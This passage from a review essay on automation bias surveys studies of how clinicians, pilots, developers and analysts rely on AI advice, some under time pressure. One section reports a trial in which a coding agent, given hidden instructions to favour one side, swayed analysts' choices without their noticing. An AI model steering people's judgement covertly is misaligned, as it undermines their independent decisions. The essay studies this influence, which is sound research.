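More experienced professionals relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted them into four groups by years of experience, and each step up lowered the normalised weight by 0.06 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). From the lowest group (under five years) to the highest (over 15), the difference would be 0.18, three times the effect of the countdown. Only two people were in the lowest group, though, so most of the evidence comes from comparing people with five to ten years' experience with those who had more than 15.

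The model that estimated the effect of experience did not include time pressure, so it is unclear whether the most experienced people still relied less on the AI when they were timed. The two results together therefore do not establish that experience protects hurried experts from automation bias.

Two sets of invented figures show how much this leaves open. Suppose the 15 most experienced people gave the AI a weight of 0.46 with or without the countdown, while the other 13 went from 0.50 to 0.63. Experience would then have protected people from the effects of time pressure. Now suppose the less experienced people stayed at 0.57 throughout, while the most experienced went from 0.40 to 0.51. Time pressure would then have removed most of the veterans' extra independence from the AI. Both sets of figures produce overall averages of about 0.48 and 0.54, and an average gap between the groups close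 to the one Rosbach and colleagues found.

Lower reliance also doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, since experienced people may make too little use of accurate advice, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. It would help to know whether the veterans were more accurate on their own, and whether the advice they resisted was mostly wrong. Greater consistency among the veterans could also explain part of the result, because steadier answers lower the normalised weight.

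People who were more confident in their unaided estimate later relied on the AI slightly less (p = 0.050), but those who were more confident in their final estimate had relied on it more. The second result may reflect reassurance, since experts whose final estimate was close to the AI's had a reason to feel sure. The countdown hardly changed people's confidence in the estimates they made with the AI.

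### Advice that shares the expert's mistake

The companion paper examines a different danger, that the AI's figure may make an expert more confident in a mistake when both overestimate the tumour share. Rosbach and colleagues treat this as a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They expected time pressure to strengthen the effect but concluded that it weakened it.

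They selected 216 cases in which the expert's first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate were all too high or all too low, and the final estimate was off by more than five points. They then measured how the final estimate's distance from the AI's figure depended on the first estimate's distance from it. The coefficient was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. If an expert's first estimate was 10 points from the AI's figure, the final estimate would on average be about 6.5 points from it without the countdown and 5.6 points with it.

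Experts moved about 35 per cent of the way to the AI's figure when they had time and 44 per cent when they were hurried. This is the same rise in reliance expressed differently, so it adds little independent evidence that confirmation bias weakened. The difference of 9 percentage points is also only about 1.4 times its standard error, which is too small to rule out chance.

Rosbach and colleagues recognise that someone who gave all advice the same weight could produce such a coefficient without any confirmation bias. They therefore also compared advice within 15 points of the expert's first estimate with advice further away. The nearby advice had a weight of 0.60 and the distant advice 0.43. The 0.60 figure is imprecise because it is hard to separate the influence of advice from that of a first estimate close to it. They did not repeat this comparison with and without the countdown, which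 would show whether experts still favour advice close to their own estimate when hurried.

### Trauma doctors who answered before the advice came

In an emergency, speed can limit automation bias because an expert may decide before the machine makes a recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers with training in trauma care, 22 of whom were still residents or fellows. Participants listened to 12 recorded cases based on real injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each recording lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had another 30 seconds after it ended to finish answering.

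In some cases, a display summarised the patient's condition as the recording played. In others, it also showed recommendations at the end. The researchers wrote these recommendations themselves to control their accuracy and gave each participant 12, three of which were wrong. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

In about half of all decisions, participants chose their first answer after the ambulance crew's report and the hospital's first vital signs, before they heard the findings of the physical examination. Klein's fire commanders worked in much the same way. In 134 of the 408 decisions for which the system had a recommendation, participants answered and moved on before it appeared.

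Participants who saw a recommendation seldom changed their answers. In 31 cases they had the right answer before seeing a wrong recommendation, and they abandoned it in two. In 66 cases they had the wrong answer before seeing a correct recommendation, and they corrected it in 15. They changed their answers more often when the advice was right, but with so few changes the difference could be due to chance.

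Participants might have done better to change their decisions more often. Without AI, they were right in only about 56 per cent of decisions, since the researchers had chosen hard cases, while the recommendations were right 75 per cent of the time. If the participants' errors were independent of the system's, the system would have been right in about 71 per cent of disagreements. Twelve participants said they had ignored the recommendations. Some thought the advice lacked nuance or distrusted it because they did not know how the system had been trained.

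Participants made significantly more accurate decisions with the summary and recommendations than without AI, but the recommendations probably explain only part of the improvement. When participants chose their final answer before any recommendation appeared, they were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent without AI.

The rarity of negative consultations is an encouraging sign that experts may resist bad advice in a hurry, but every case had a time limit, so Mastrianni and colleagues cannot show whether the same doctors would have been more or less receptive with longer to think. Participants ran out of time in only eight of 816 decisions, so the limit was not very tight. Because the recommendations came last, the doctors' resistance may also reflect the reluctance to change an answer that Cao and colleagues found among non-specialists. One surgical resident worried that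 a junior doctor might find it harder to go against the AI in a real emergency.

### Pilots and programmers

In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007) had 93 regional airline pilots look up information in six scenarios to reach a diagnosis and a decision. Time pressure greatly reduced both the pilots' search for information and the accuracy of their diagnoses, though they did not necessarily search less because a machine gave them the first piece of information. The harm was greater when some of the information conflicted with the rest, which is when a thorough search matters most.

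The researchers also varied whether the initial information came from automation or another source, and unexpectedly this made no difference. The pilots therefore seem to have skipped checks because they were hurried, not because they deferred to machines in particular. This fits a broad version of heuristic acceptance, in which people settle for the first explanation they have. The pilots' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and the more confident pilots had looked at less information.

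Programmers can decide how much of a job to give to an AI as well as whether to accept its output. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 40 experienced freelance developers to build a web application in either one hour or four hours. Participants could use any AI tools they liked, and software recorded their screens and keystrokes.

The researchers then used a language model to estimate how many steps each project would have taken without AI. Their offloading score is the share of those steps that the tools saved. If a developer took 10 steps and would have needed 16 without AI, the score is 6/16, or 0.375. The average was 0.45 for developers with one hour and 0.31 for those with four (p = 0.018). Developers with one hour also reused the AI's output directly in 26 per cent of classified interactions, compared with 12 per cent for those with four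 hours. They rejected it in 16 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the four-hour group.

These developers used the tools differently when time was short, but the experiment provides little evidence about automation bias, because the researchers planted no wrong advice and someone with an hour to build an application has good reason to delegate more of it. Padmakumar and colleagues were also testing their measure more than the effect of time pressure. They took it as established that time pressure increases reliance, and judged measures by whether they detected the increase. The share of code that came from AI, the number of interactions with the tools and developers' reported mental load did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers attribute this to insensitive measures, but a sceptic could take it as a sign that the effect is small.

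### Studies that come close

An earlier pathology study, *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning*, set a deadline for a whole batch of slides instead of a countdown for each image. Pathologists with an average of 4.5 years' experience had an hour to judge 100 slides, some with a microscope and others with an AI that highlighted abnormal areas and displayed a probability. A batch deadline is closer to routine laboratory work, where, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, pressure comes from the volume of specimens. After a three-hour break, the pathologists switched groups and worked without a time limit. Because the timed session always came first, practice could affect any comparison between hurried and unhurried work, and so could the change of method.

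Researchers have often varied the time available to pilots and officers without testing whether they accept a machine's advice. Nikolic and Sarter (2007) studied how time pressure and the design of the automation affected the way 12 airline pilots diagnosed and recovered from errors during a simulated flight. Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella (1998), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making*, analysed 74 simulated air battles run by 29 top commanders of the Israeli Air Force. That study examined how commanders cope with missing information rather than how they decide whether to trust a recommendation.

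Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues ran the strike-planning experiment in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* with 16 participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rather than military experts. Time pressure doubled the odds of heavier use of the automation. However, the hurried version also reversed the mission priorities with 90 seconds left, so participants had to plan again, which gave them another reason to use the automation. The researchers caution that trained Navy planners might behave differently.

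One participant was a very experienced US Air Force officer who had long used computers to design flight plans. He accepted the program's plan as "good enough" and changed his approach little under pressure. His experience had taught him to trust such tools, though one officer's behavior doesn't show how experts in general would respond. Some of the students refused to use the program because they did not know how it worked and thought they could do better by hand.

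## Experiments with experts who are not hurried

Time pressure can only weaken doubts that experts already have, so it matters how sceptical they are without it. Experiments without a deadline have had mixed results. In some, experienced professionals accepted wrong advice or missed problems that a program had also missed. In others, professionals gave an accurate algorithm too little weight, which made their own judgments less accurate.

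### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Some of the strongest evidence of over-reliance comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with a suggested grade on the screen. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it, and 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set were wrong. The first two columns of figures below show the radiologists' accuracy as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, and the other two are calculated from those.

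| Readers | Correct grades, right suggestion | Correct grades, wrong suggestion | Wrong suggestions accepted, at most | d′, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 0.8 |

The calculation counts every wrong grade as an accepted wrong suggestion. Some radiologists may have picked a different wrong grade. If so, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were better at telling right advice from wrong (a higher d′) than the table shows.

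Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced readers were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. The very experienced readers seem to have noticed some of the errors, because if they had simply distrusted the program, they would have rejected more of the right suggestions too. Even so, they gave the wrong grade to more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

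As in the autism study, the fall from 82 to 46 per cent reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

The inexperienced readers also did worse than the program. If the figures for right suggestions apply to the 28 in the main set, these readers graded about 62 per cent of the 40 mammograms correctly, while someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent. They rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and at least a fifth of the wrong ones. Because most of the suggestions were right, they lost more correct grades this way than they gained. The very experienced readers scored about 71 per cent, about the same as the program.

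### Cancers the software did not flag

In July 2026 Yan Chen and colleagues published an experiment in the journal *Radiology* that tested omission errors using the real mistakes of a commercial AI tool. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service judged 60 mammography cases unaided, then again six weeks later with the tool marking suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers the tool missed fell from 71 per cent unaided (ten cancers) to 39 per cent with the tool (five or six).

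Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly less scrutiny of those cancers. Readers made 0.44 fixations a second, compared with 0.47 unaided, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Together, these figures imply that readers spent about a tenth less time looking steadily at the image, but the share of cancers they found fell by almost half. Less looking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and, with no mark beside it, decided that it was nothing.

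On the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, readers sent fewer women for further tests than when they worked alone. Median specificity rose from 21 to 39 per cent, the opposite of what is usually feared from false alarms. In one healthy case, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided, but only two did so with the tool, although it displayed three marks. Those marks had low scores (two of 35 per cent and one of 10 per cent), and a low score may reassure a reader who was already worried about the same spot.

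With the tool, readers became less inclined to call a case abnormal, whether the tool missed a cancer or raised a false alarm. The session with the tool always came second, so some of this shift could reflect a general change between sessions.

The choice of cases also made the absence of an alarm unusually misleading. The set contained 40 cases with cancer and 20 without, and the tool was wrong on 28 of the 60. Cancer was present in 26 of the 40 cases where it raised an alarm and in 14 of the 20 where it did not, so an alarm carried no useful information. Cancer is much rarer in routine screening. Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also reviews, found it in five or six of every 1,000 women, so almost every case that a decent tool leaves unmarked will be healthy. Relaxing a little when the tool raises no alarm may therefore be sensible in the clinic,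 but the experiment shows the errors this habit can cause on the rare occasions when the tool misses a cancer.

### Physicians and language models

A reader can check a mark on a mammogram by inspecting the place it points to, but checking a language model's diagnosis, written in fluent prose, can take as much reasoning as making the diagnosis.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they chose. One group received the model's normal suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had planted in three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, even though they were free to skip the advice. Training evidently did not make these physicians immune to bad advice, but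 the trial cannot show whether it helped because there was no untrained group.

People may be as vulnerable to bad advice from a human as from an algorithm. In another experiment covered by the same review, physicians received identical wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. Doctors' apparent special deference to machines may partly reflect how they ordinarily treat a second opinion.

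A third trial found that a good adviser had almost no effect on physicians' diagnoses. Its 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so physicians who copied its answers would have done much better. The researchers suggested that physicians might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but they did not test these explanations.

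The physicians in the first trial did worse with a model that had planted errors, and those in the third gained little from a model that was usually right. An inability to tell when to accept the model's diagnosis over their own could explain both results.

### Analysts who took the agent's side

In a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic, 50 data analysts sided with an AI agent in 86 per cent of the decisions where a coin toss had decided the agent's opinion. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a programme or treatment. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour, studying data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommending whether to extend or end an advisory service for its members.

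*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists several choices in the analysis that had two defensible answers. Analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could assess all members or only the farms that had enrolled. They could count each farm equally or in proportion to its output. They could compare farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments, or how productivity had changed over time. For each choice, hidden instructions told the agent which side to favour. The agent had to argue honestly and give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

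If analysts had ignored the agent, they would have agreed with it half the time by chance. Agreement of 86 per cent would result if the agent's recommendation determined 72 per cent of the choices and analysts split evenly on the other 28 per cent. The effect estimated in the trial was the same size. Analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

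According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press report, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a side in 77 per cent of decisions. In 39 per cent of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who already had a view switched sides 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them. This was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed, which implies that they switched only about 7 per cent of the time when it agreed.

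The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. It had more influence through the earlier steps. The sides assigned on the four analytical choices correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent from always guessing the more common recommendation.

### Why deference is not always error

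None of this counts as a commission error, because both options in each choice were reasonable. An analyst who measured yield per hectare because the agent suggested it made a reasonable choice, and would have made another if the random assignment had gone the other way. The trial therefore cannot show how often these analysts would have accepted a mistake. They might have resisted wrong advice more, since an invalid method leaves signs that a trained analyst can find.

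The analysts also had good reason to think the agent competent. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 55 per cent of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. Someone who has just watched an assistant write sound code quickly may reasonably accept its opinion on an open question too, although skill at coding is weak evidence of good judgement about farm policy.

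The result is still relevant to whether experts are intuitively sceptical of a machine's advice. If their first reaction were doubt, they could easily act on it when a choice had no right answer, because overruling the agent would not make them less accurate. These analysts had an hour to think and rarely overruled it.

They were also mostly unaware of being influenced. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes something similar among estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience. When researchers altered the prices on listings, the changes swayed the professionals' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted that the listed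 price had affected them, while the professionals largely denied it and credited their own judgement. More time to reflect will not help people much if they have not noticed the influence.

The analysts were experts only in a limited sense. They knew the statistical methods but were new to agriculture, and almost a third had no more than two years' professional experience. Like Kahneman and Klein's auditor, they were skilled in one part of the job and not in another. The agent was also instructed to argue for one side, which commercial agents normally are not. But an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91 per cent of test runs. Many analysts using the same agent could therefore reach the same recommendation, each believing it to be an independent judgement.

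### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found the opposite problem among 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. An AI gave the probability that each patient had a given condition, and its predictions were more accurate than those of 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing these predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, although seeing the patient's clinical history did, so they knew how to use extra information of a familiar kind.

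They faced no explicit time limit. But most of them worked for companies that pay by the case, so they still had a reason to be quick.

The economists compared each radiologist with an ideal reasoner who combines two pieces of evidence correctly. The calculation uses odds, in which a 20 per cent probability becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25. The strength of the AI's evidence is the number of times likelier its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if not. The model is:

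log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The ideal reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1, which amounts to multiplying the two numbers. Agarwal and colleagues call overweighting the AI relative to one's own judgement (b greater than d) automation bias, and underweighting it (b less than d) automation neglect.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia, and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely if the patient has it as if they don't.

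| Reader | b | d | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 1 | 1 | 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 | 69% |
| Automation neglect | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 43% |
| Automation bias | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | 82% |

A reader who orders follow-up above 50 per cent would do nothing in the second case, although the evidence called for action.

This method requires knowing what the radiologist thought without the AI, so Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists read the same X-rays with and without its predictions, either at least two weeks apart or with the unaided reading first. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the economists counted a condition as present if the average probability given by five experienced chest radiologists was above 50%. They then used a machine-learning model to estimate, from the unaided readings, how often a condition was present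 for each combination of a radiologist's opinion and an AI prediction. They took that estimate as the ideal answer and compared it with what the radiologist reported when the AI was available.

In the best-fitting model, radiologists showed automation neglect and also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist who sees a faint shadow might think disease 60 per cent likely, which is odds of 1.5. Taken alone, the AI's prediction is three times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. But because it mostly reflects the same shadow, it should multiply the radiologist's odds by only 1.2, which gives a probability of 64 per cent. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice multiplies the odds by 3 and reaches 82 per cent. One who also underweights the AI, with b = 0.5, reaches 72 per cent.

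A radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still move too far towards it in a particular case, which is how accurate predictions can do harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting alone never makes AI assistance harmful, because someone who underreacts still moves in the right direction. Counting the same evidence twice, however, can push them past the right answer. In the experiment, the AI helped when it was confident and hurt when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were confident.

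This is poor reliability weighting, because the radiologists adjusted towards the AI but not in proportion to what it added to their own knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of the AI. Distrust of the AI does not seem to be the main cause, since only 16 per cent thought it inaccurate after a training session with 50 examples. The economists calculate that it would be best to leave most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and that shared decisions would be worthwhile far more often if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

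### Forecasters who discounted an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) also found, in *Algorithm appreciation*, that professionals discounted good advice. Their main finding was that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the true figure. The weight of advice averaged 0.45 when the estimate was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. Researchers asked to predict the outcome of a similar experiment expected the reverse.

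The preference for algorithmic advice was weaker among people who make forecasts for a living. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals and found that the professionals relied less on the advice, which made them less accurate than if they had listened to it.

Intuitive scepticism predicts this kind of doubt, but the result gives no reason to think that the doubt is skilled. One of the tasks was again to guess a stranger's weight. National security work offers no practice at that, so these professionals had no learned patterns to help them recognise a suspicious estimate. Geopolitical forecasting is not much better for developing intuition, because outcomes are irregular and feedback arrives late. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, these professionals are likely to be more confident than their intuition warrants. They may have been protecting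 a general belief in their own judgement, which could make them resist human advisers just as much as algorithms.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. Dratsch and colleagues looked at what happened when advice was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues asked whether its overall influence matched its value. The same person can follow wrong advice and still give advice too little weight. For example, a radiologist who underweights the AI, with b = 0.5, might think a condition 35 per cent likely. If the AI wrongly signals disease with a strength of 9, she moves to 62 per cent and orders unnecessary follow-up. Counting only commission errors like this one would make her look too trusting, even though an ideal reasoner would have moved further, to 83 per cent.

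The source of the errors also matters. Researchers who plant mistakes can put a confident wrong answer on any image, whereas a real program's mistakes tend to fall on hard images, where its stated probability is often closer to the middle and the reader has some warning. Twelve errors in 40 is also far more than is realistic for a system in clinical use, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Chen and colleagues used natural errors but selected the cases so that errors were common.

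Trust built up in advance is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The ten correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment should have encouraged reliance. But Agarwal and colleagues also showed their radiologists evidence that the AI had matched or beaten specialists, and the radiologists still underweighted it. The radiologists also knew that the AI saw only the X-ray and not the patient's history. That is a good reason to discount its advice when the history is available, and it may have led them to discount it in other cases too.

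The form of the advice probably has a larger effect. A reader must accept or reject a verdict such as a suggested BI-RADS grade, but can move part of the way toward a suggested probability and end up on the same side of the decision as before. Experiments with verdicts therefore record full acceptances and miss small shifts, whereas experiments with probabilities detect every small shift and can show that most of them were too small.

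Advice also differs in how hard it is to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that AI has improved detection in trials of mammography and colonoscopy because the software marks a spot that the doctor can look at. A language model's diagnosis doesn't point to a spot, and neither does a suggested grade for a whole mammogram. The absence of a mark is hardest to check, because the reader would have to search the entire image again. This would explain why Chen's readers could dismiss false alarms but missed unmarked cancers. The review presents the idea as a hypothesis, and none of these experiments varied ease of checking while keeping the images and readers the same.

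### When experience protects

How much experience helps may also depend on how easy the AI's advice is to check. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and some of the AI's false alarms marked harmless variations that resemble one, such as a small widening where a vessel branches off. Inexperienced readers rated such scans as clearly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

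Thirty readings per group is very few, and they come from only a handful of people. Still, it makes sense that the veterans resisted the AI completely on this task. The AI points to a particular vessel, and a specialist who has seen hundreds of harmless widenings can recognise another one. The very experienced readers in Dratsch's experiment had to grade the whole image, with no particular feature to show whether their grade or the AI's was right, and they deferred to the AI much more often.

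Skill offers less protection when the software fails to flag a problem. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used it. They had the most room to decline because they were the most able to find cancers that the software had not marked. But if the researchers identified the best readers by their unaided scores in the same experiment, some of the decline may be due to chance, since people picked for a high score tend to score lower the next time.

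In the trial with Anthropic's agent, years of experience, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how far analysts deferred to it. Fifty people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The task also made a weak effect likely, because expertise helps people find mistakes and the agent's side of each choice contained none.

Experts behaved differently when there were mistakes to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while using one AI agent to complete a company's hiring test for data scientists. Participants who delegated more work to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Those with more data science expertise more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they completed less as a result. Because participants chose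 how to work, the study cannot establish that the extra scrutiny caused the better solutions.

More experienced pathologists also adjusted their estimates less towards an AI's, but such resistance can reduce accuracy, as it did for the national security professionals. Resistance was useful among the aneurysm readers, who did not change their ratings in response to false alarms, and to a lesser degree among the very experienced mammogram readers, who rejected wrong suggestions more often than right ones.

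A deadline would probably affect these experts differently. A specialist who recognises a harmless widening at a glance may need only a few seconds to dismiss the AI's alarm. The data scientists guarded against the agent's errors by examining its work in detail, and they were already giving up part of the test to do so. With less time, they would have to give up more of the test or check less of the agent's work.

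## Records from workplaces where experts use algorithms

Hospitals, courts and public agencies keep records that let researchers count how often staff overruled an algorithm. These records cover thousands of real decisions by experts who have to answer for them and have other cases waiting, conditions that are hard to reproduce in an experiment. But the records rarely show what the expert would have decided without the algorithm, or whether the expert or the algorithm was right.

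### Radiologists who came to accept more of an AI's alerts

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 lung scans at a large American hospital system between 2012 and 2024. Doctors had ordered each scan to check for a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The hospitals introduced an AI tool in stages from 2019 to 2022, so only 62,915 scans and 187 radiologists are from the period with AI. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the reading queue and displays an orange alert with a heat map of the suspicious area.

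Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84 per cent of the scans that the AI flagged and found none in 97 per cent of those it did not flag. They diagnosed a clot in only about one scan in ten overall, so even radiologists who ignored the AI would have agreed with most of its negative results. The higher agreement on unflagged scans therefore does not show that they trusted the AI more when it flagged nothing.

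In the first year, radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12 per cent, and the rate then held roughly steady. Radiologists may have learned from patients' later results that the AI was usually right. If they had given it too little weight at first, as those in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did, rejecting fewer of its flags would be an improvement. But they may also have slipped into automation bias and stopped judging the flagged scans for themselves. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and the resulting liability.

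The records fit both learning and automation bias, which have opposite implications for patients. If 88 of every 100 flagged scans contained a clot, radiologists who rejected 30 missed at least 18 clots, while those who rejected 12 may have missed none. If only 70 contained a clot, radiologists who rejected 30 may have been right every time, while those who rejected 12 accepted at least 18 false alarms. The researchers could not choose between these explanations because they had only the radiologist's diagnosis and the AI's, and did not know which scans contained a clot.

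Later scans of the same patients are a poor substitute. Only 3.8 per cent of patients had another scan within 30 days, and the published percentages imply that the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag on the first scan in 26 of them. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot in eight of the 26, and neither found one in 17. But clots can form or dissolve between scans. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36 per cent of cases.

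The records also don't include what radiologists thought before the alert arrived, although they had usually opened the scan by then. A radiologist who agreed with a flag may have deferred to it or may have found the clot herself. The group of radiologists changed too, so part of the fall in rejections could come from differences between early and late users. The average radiologist in the period with AI appears in the data for only 1.7 years, and five of the eight sites adopted the tool in 2020 or later.

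Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.11 per cent of scans before the AI and 10.25 per cent afterwards, with no clear change in the monthly rate. The AI flagged about 10.7 per cent of scans, so if radiologists had simply become more willing to accept the same flags, a fall of 18 percentage points in the rejection rate would have added about 1.9 diagnoses per 100 scans. The monthly diagnosis rate varied between 7 and 14 per cent, which could hide an increase of this size. If there was no such increase, something besides the radiologists' attitude must have changed, such as the quality of the flags or the mix of patients.

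The researchers also measured how closely radiologists looked at the AI's evidence by recording how often each one moved the cursor over the AI's image before signing a report. Those who did so for about 26 per cent of alerts agreed with 91 per cent of flags. Agreement was 81 per cent both among those who rarely looked (8 per cent of alerts) and among those who looked most often (45 per cent). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely looked relied on their own reading, while those who looked most often vetted the AI and found reasons to reject it. Disagreement could also lead radiologists to look more often, since one who sees no clot has more reason to inspect what the AI marked.

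Radiologists' experience had no clear relation to how often they accepted the algorithm's flags. Those six to ten years out of medical school accepted 87 per cent, and those 21 or more years out accepted 81 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

### More scans per radiologist, but not necessarily less time

The average radiologist read 5.3 of these lung scans a month before the AI arrived and 10.4 afterwards, or about one every three days. The study did not count the other images that radiologists read, so their total workload may not have risen. The hospitals may have given the lung scans to fewer people. Radiologists who read more scans of one type may also get better at them, which would change how much they need the AI even without time pressure.

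The average time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis hardly changed, from 3.6 hours before the AI was introduced to 3.7 hours afterwards. That time includes the wait for the scan, so it is a poor measure of how long the radiologist spent looking at the scan.

Comparing shifts comes closer to testing for depletion. Radiologists rejected 18.5 per cent of the AI's flags on day shifts, 16.3 per cent on evening shifts and 15.4 per cent on night shifts, but the differences were not statistically significant. The pattern would fit heuristic acceptance if night staff were more tired or more stretched, but night shifts can be quiet, and more of the night scans came from the emergency department. The difference in rejection rates between weekends (17.0 per cent) and weekdays (16.1 per cent) was not significant either.

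### Lung specialists who made time to check

Observing experts at work can provide some of the information missing from a hospital's database. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on ten months and more than 500 hours of observation of 40 radiologists in three departments of an American teaching hospital. The radiologists had heavy workloads and felt pressure to work quickly. They formed their own opinion before clicking to see the AI's. They often explained their reasoning aloud to trainees, so the researchers could hear many of their unaided judgements as well as their final ones.

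In the department that diagnosed lung cancer, the AI's findings differed from the radiologist's in most of the cases the researchers observed. The AI often marked extra spots as possible nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Radiologists responded by zooming in, changing the contrast, scrolling through neighbouring images and looking at older scans. One radiologist checked three marks he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Such changes of mind were common, and another radiologist considered the AI's help "worth the extra time".

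Despite pressure to work quickly, these specialists neither accepted the AI's marks unchecked, as heuristic acceptance would predict, nor dismissed them. But in the departments that read mammograms and assessed children's bone age, radiologists mostly ignored the AI or accepted its answer without much reflection. Experience does not seem to explain the difference, because senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways.

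How easily radiologists could check the AI's advice may better explain the difference between the departments. A CT scan of the lungs contains many thin cross-sections that a radiologist can view from several angles, while an ordinary X-ray gives them much less to re-examine. The three departments also differed in their AI tools and in the diagnoses they made, so this explanation is a guess. Lebovitz and colleagues studied how radiologists dealt with advice that came without reasons. They did not design the study to compare busy days with quiet ones, and the lung specialists may have checked less on their busiest days.

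### Rejecting advice because of accountability

One radiologist at the hospital knew of no colleague who looked less closely at a case because of AI, since "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". Feeling responsible can also lead experts to reject advice that is nearly always right.

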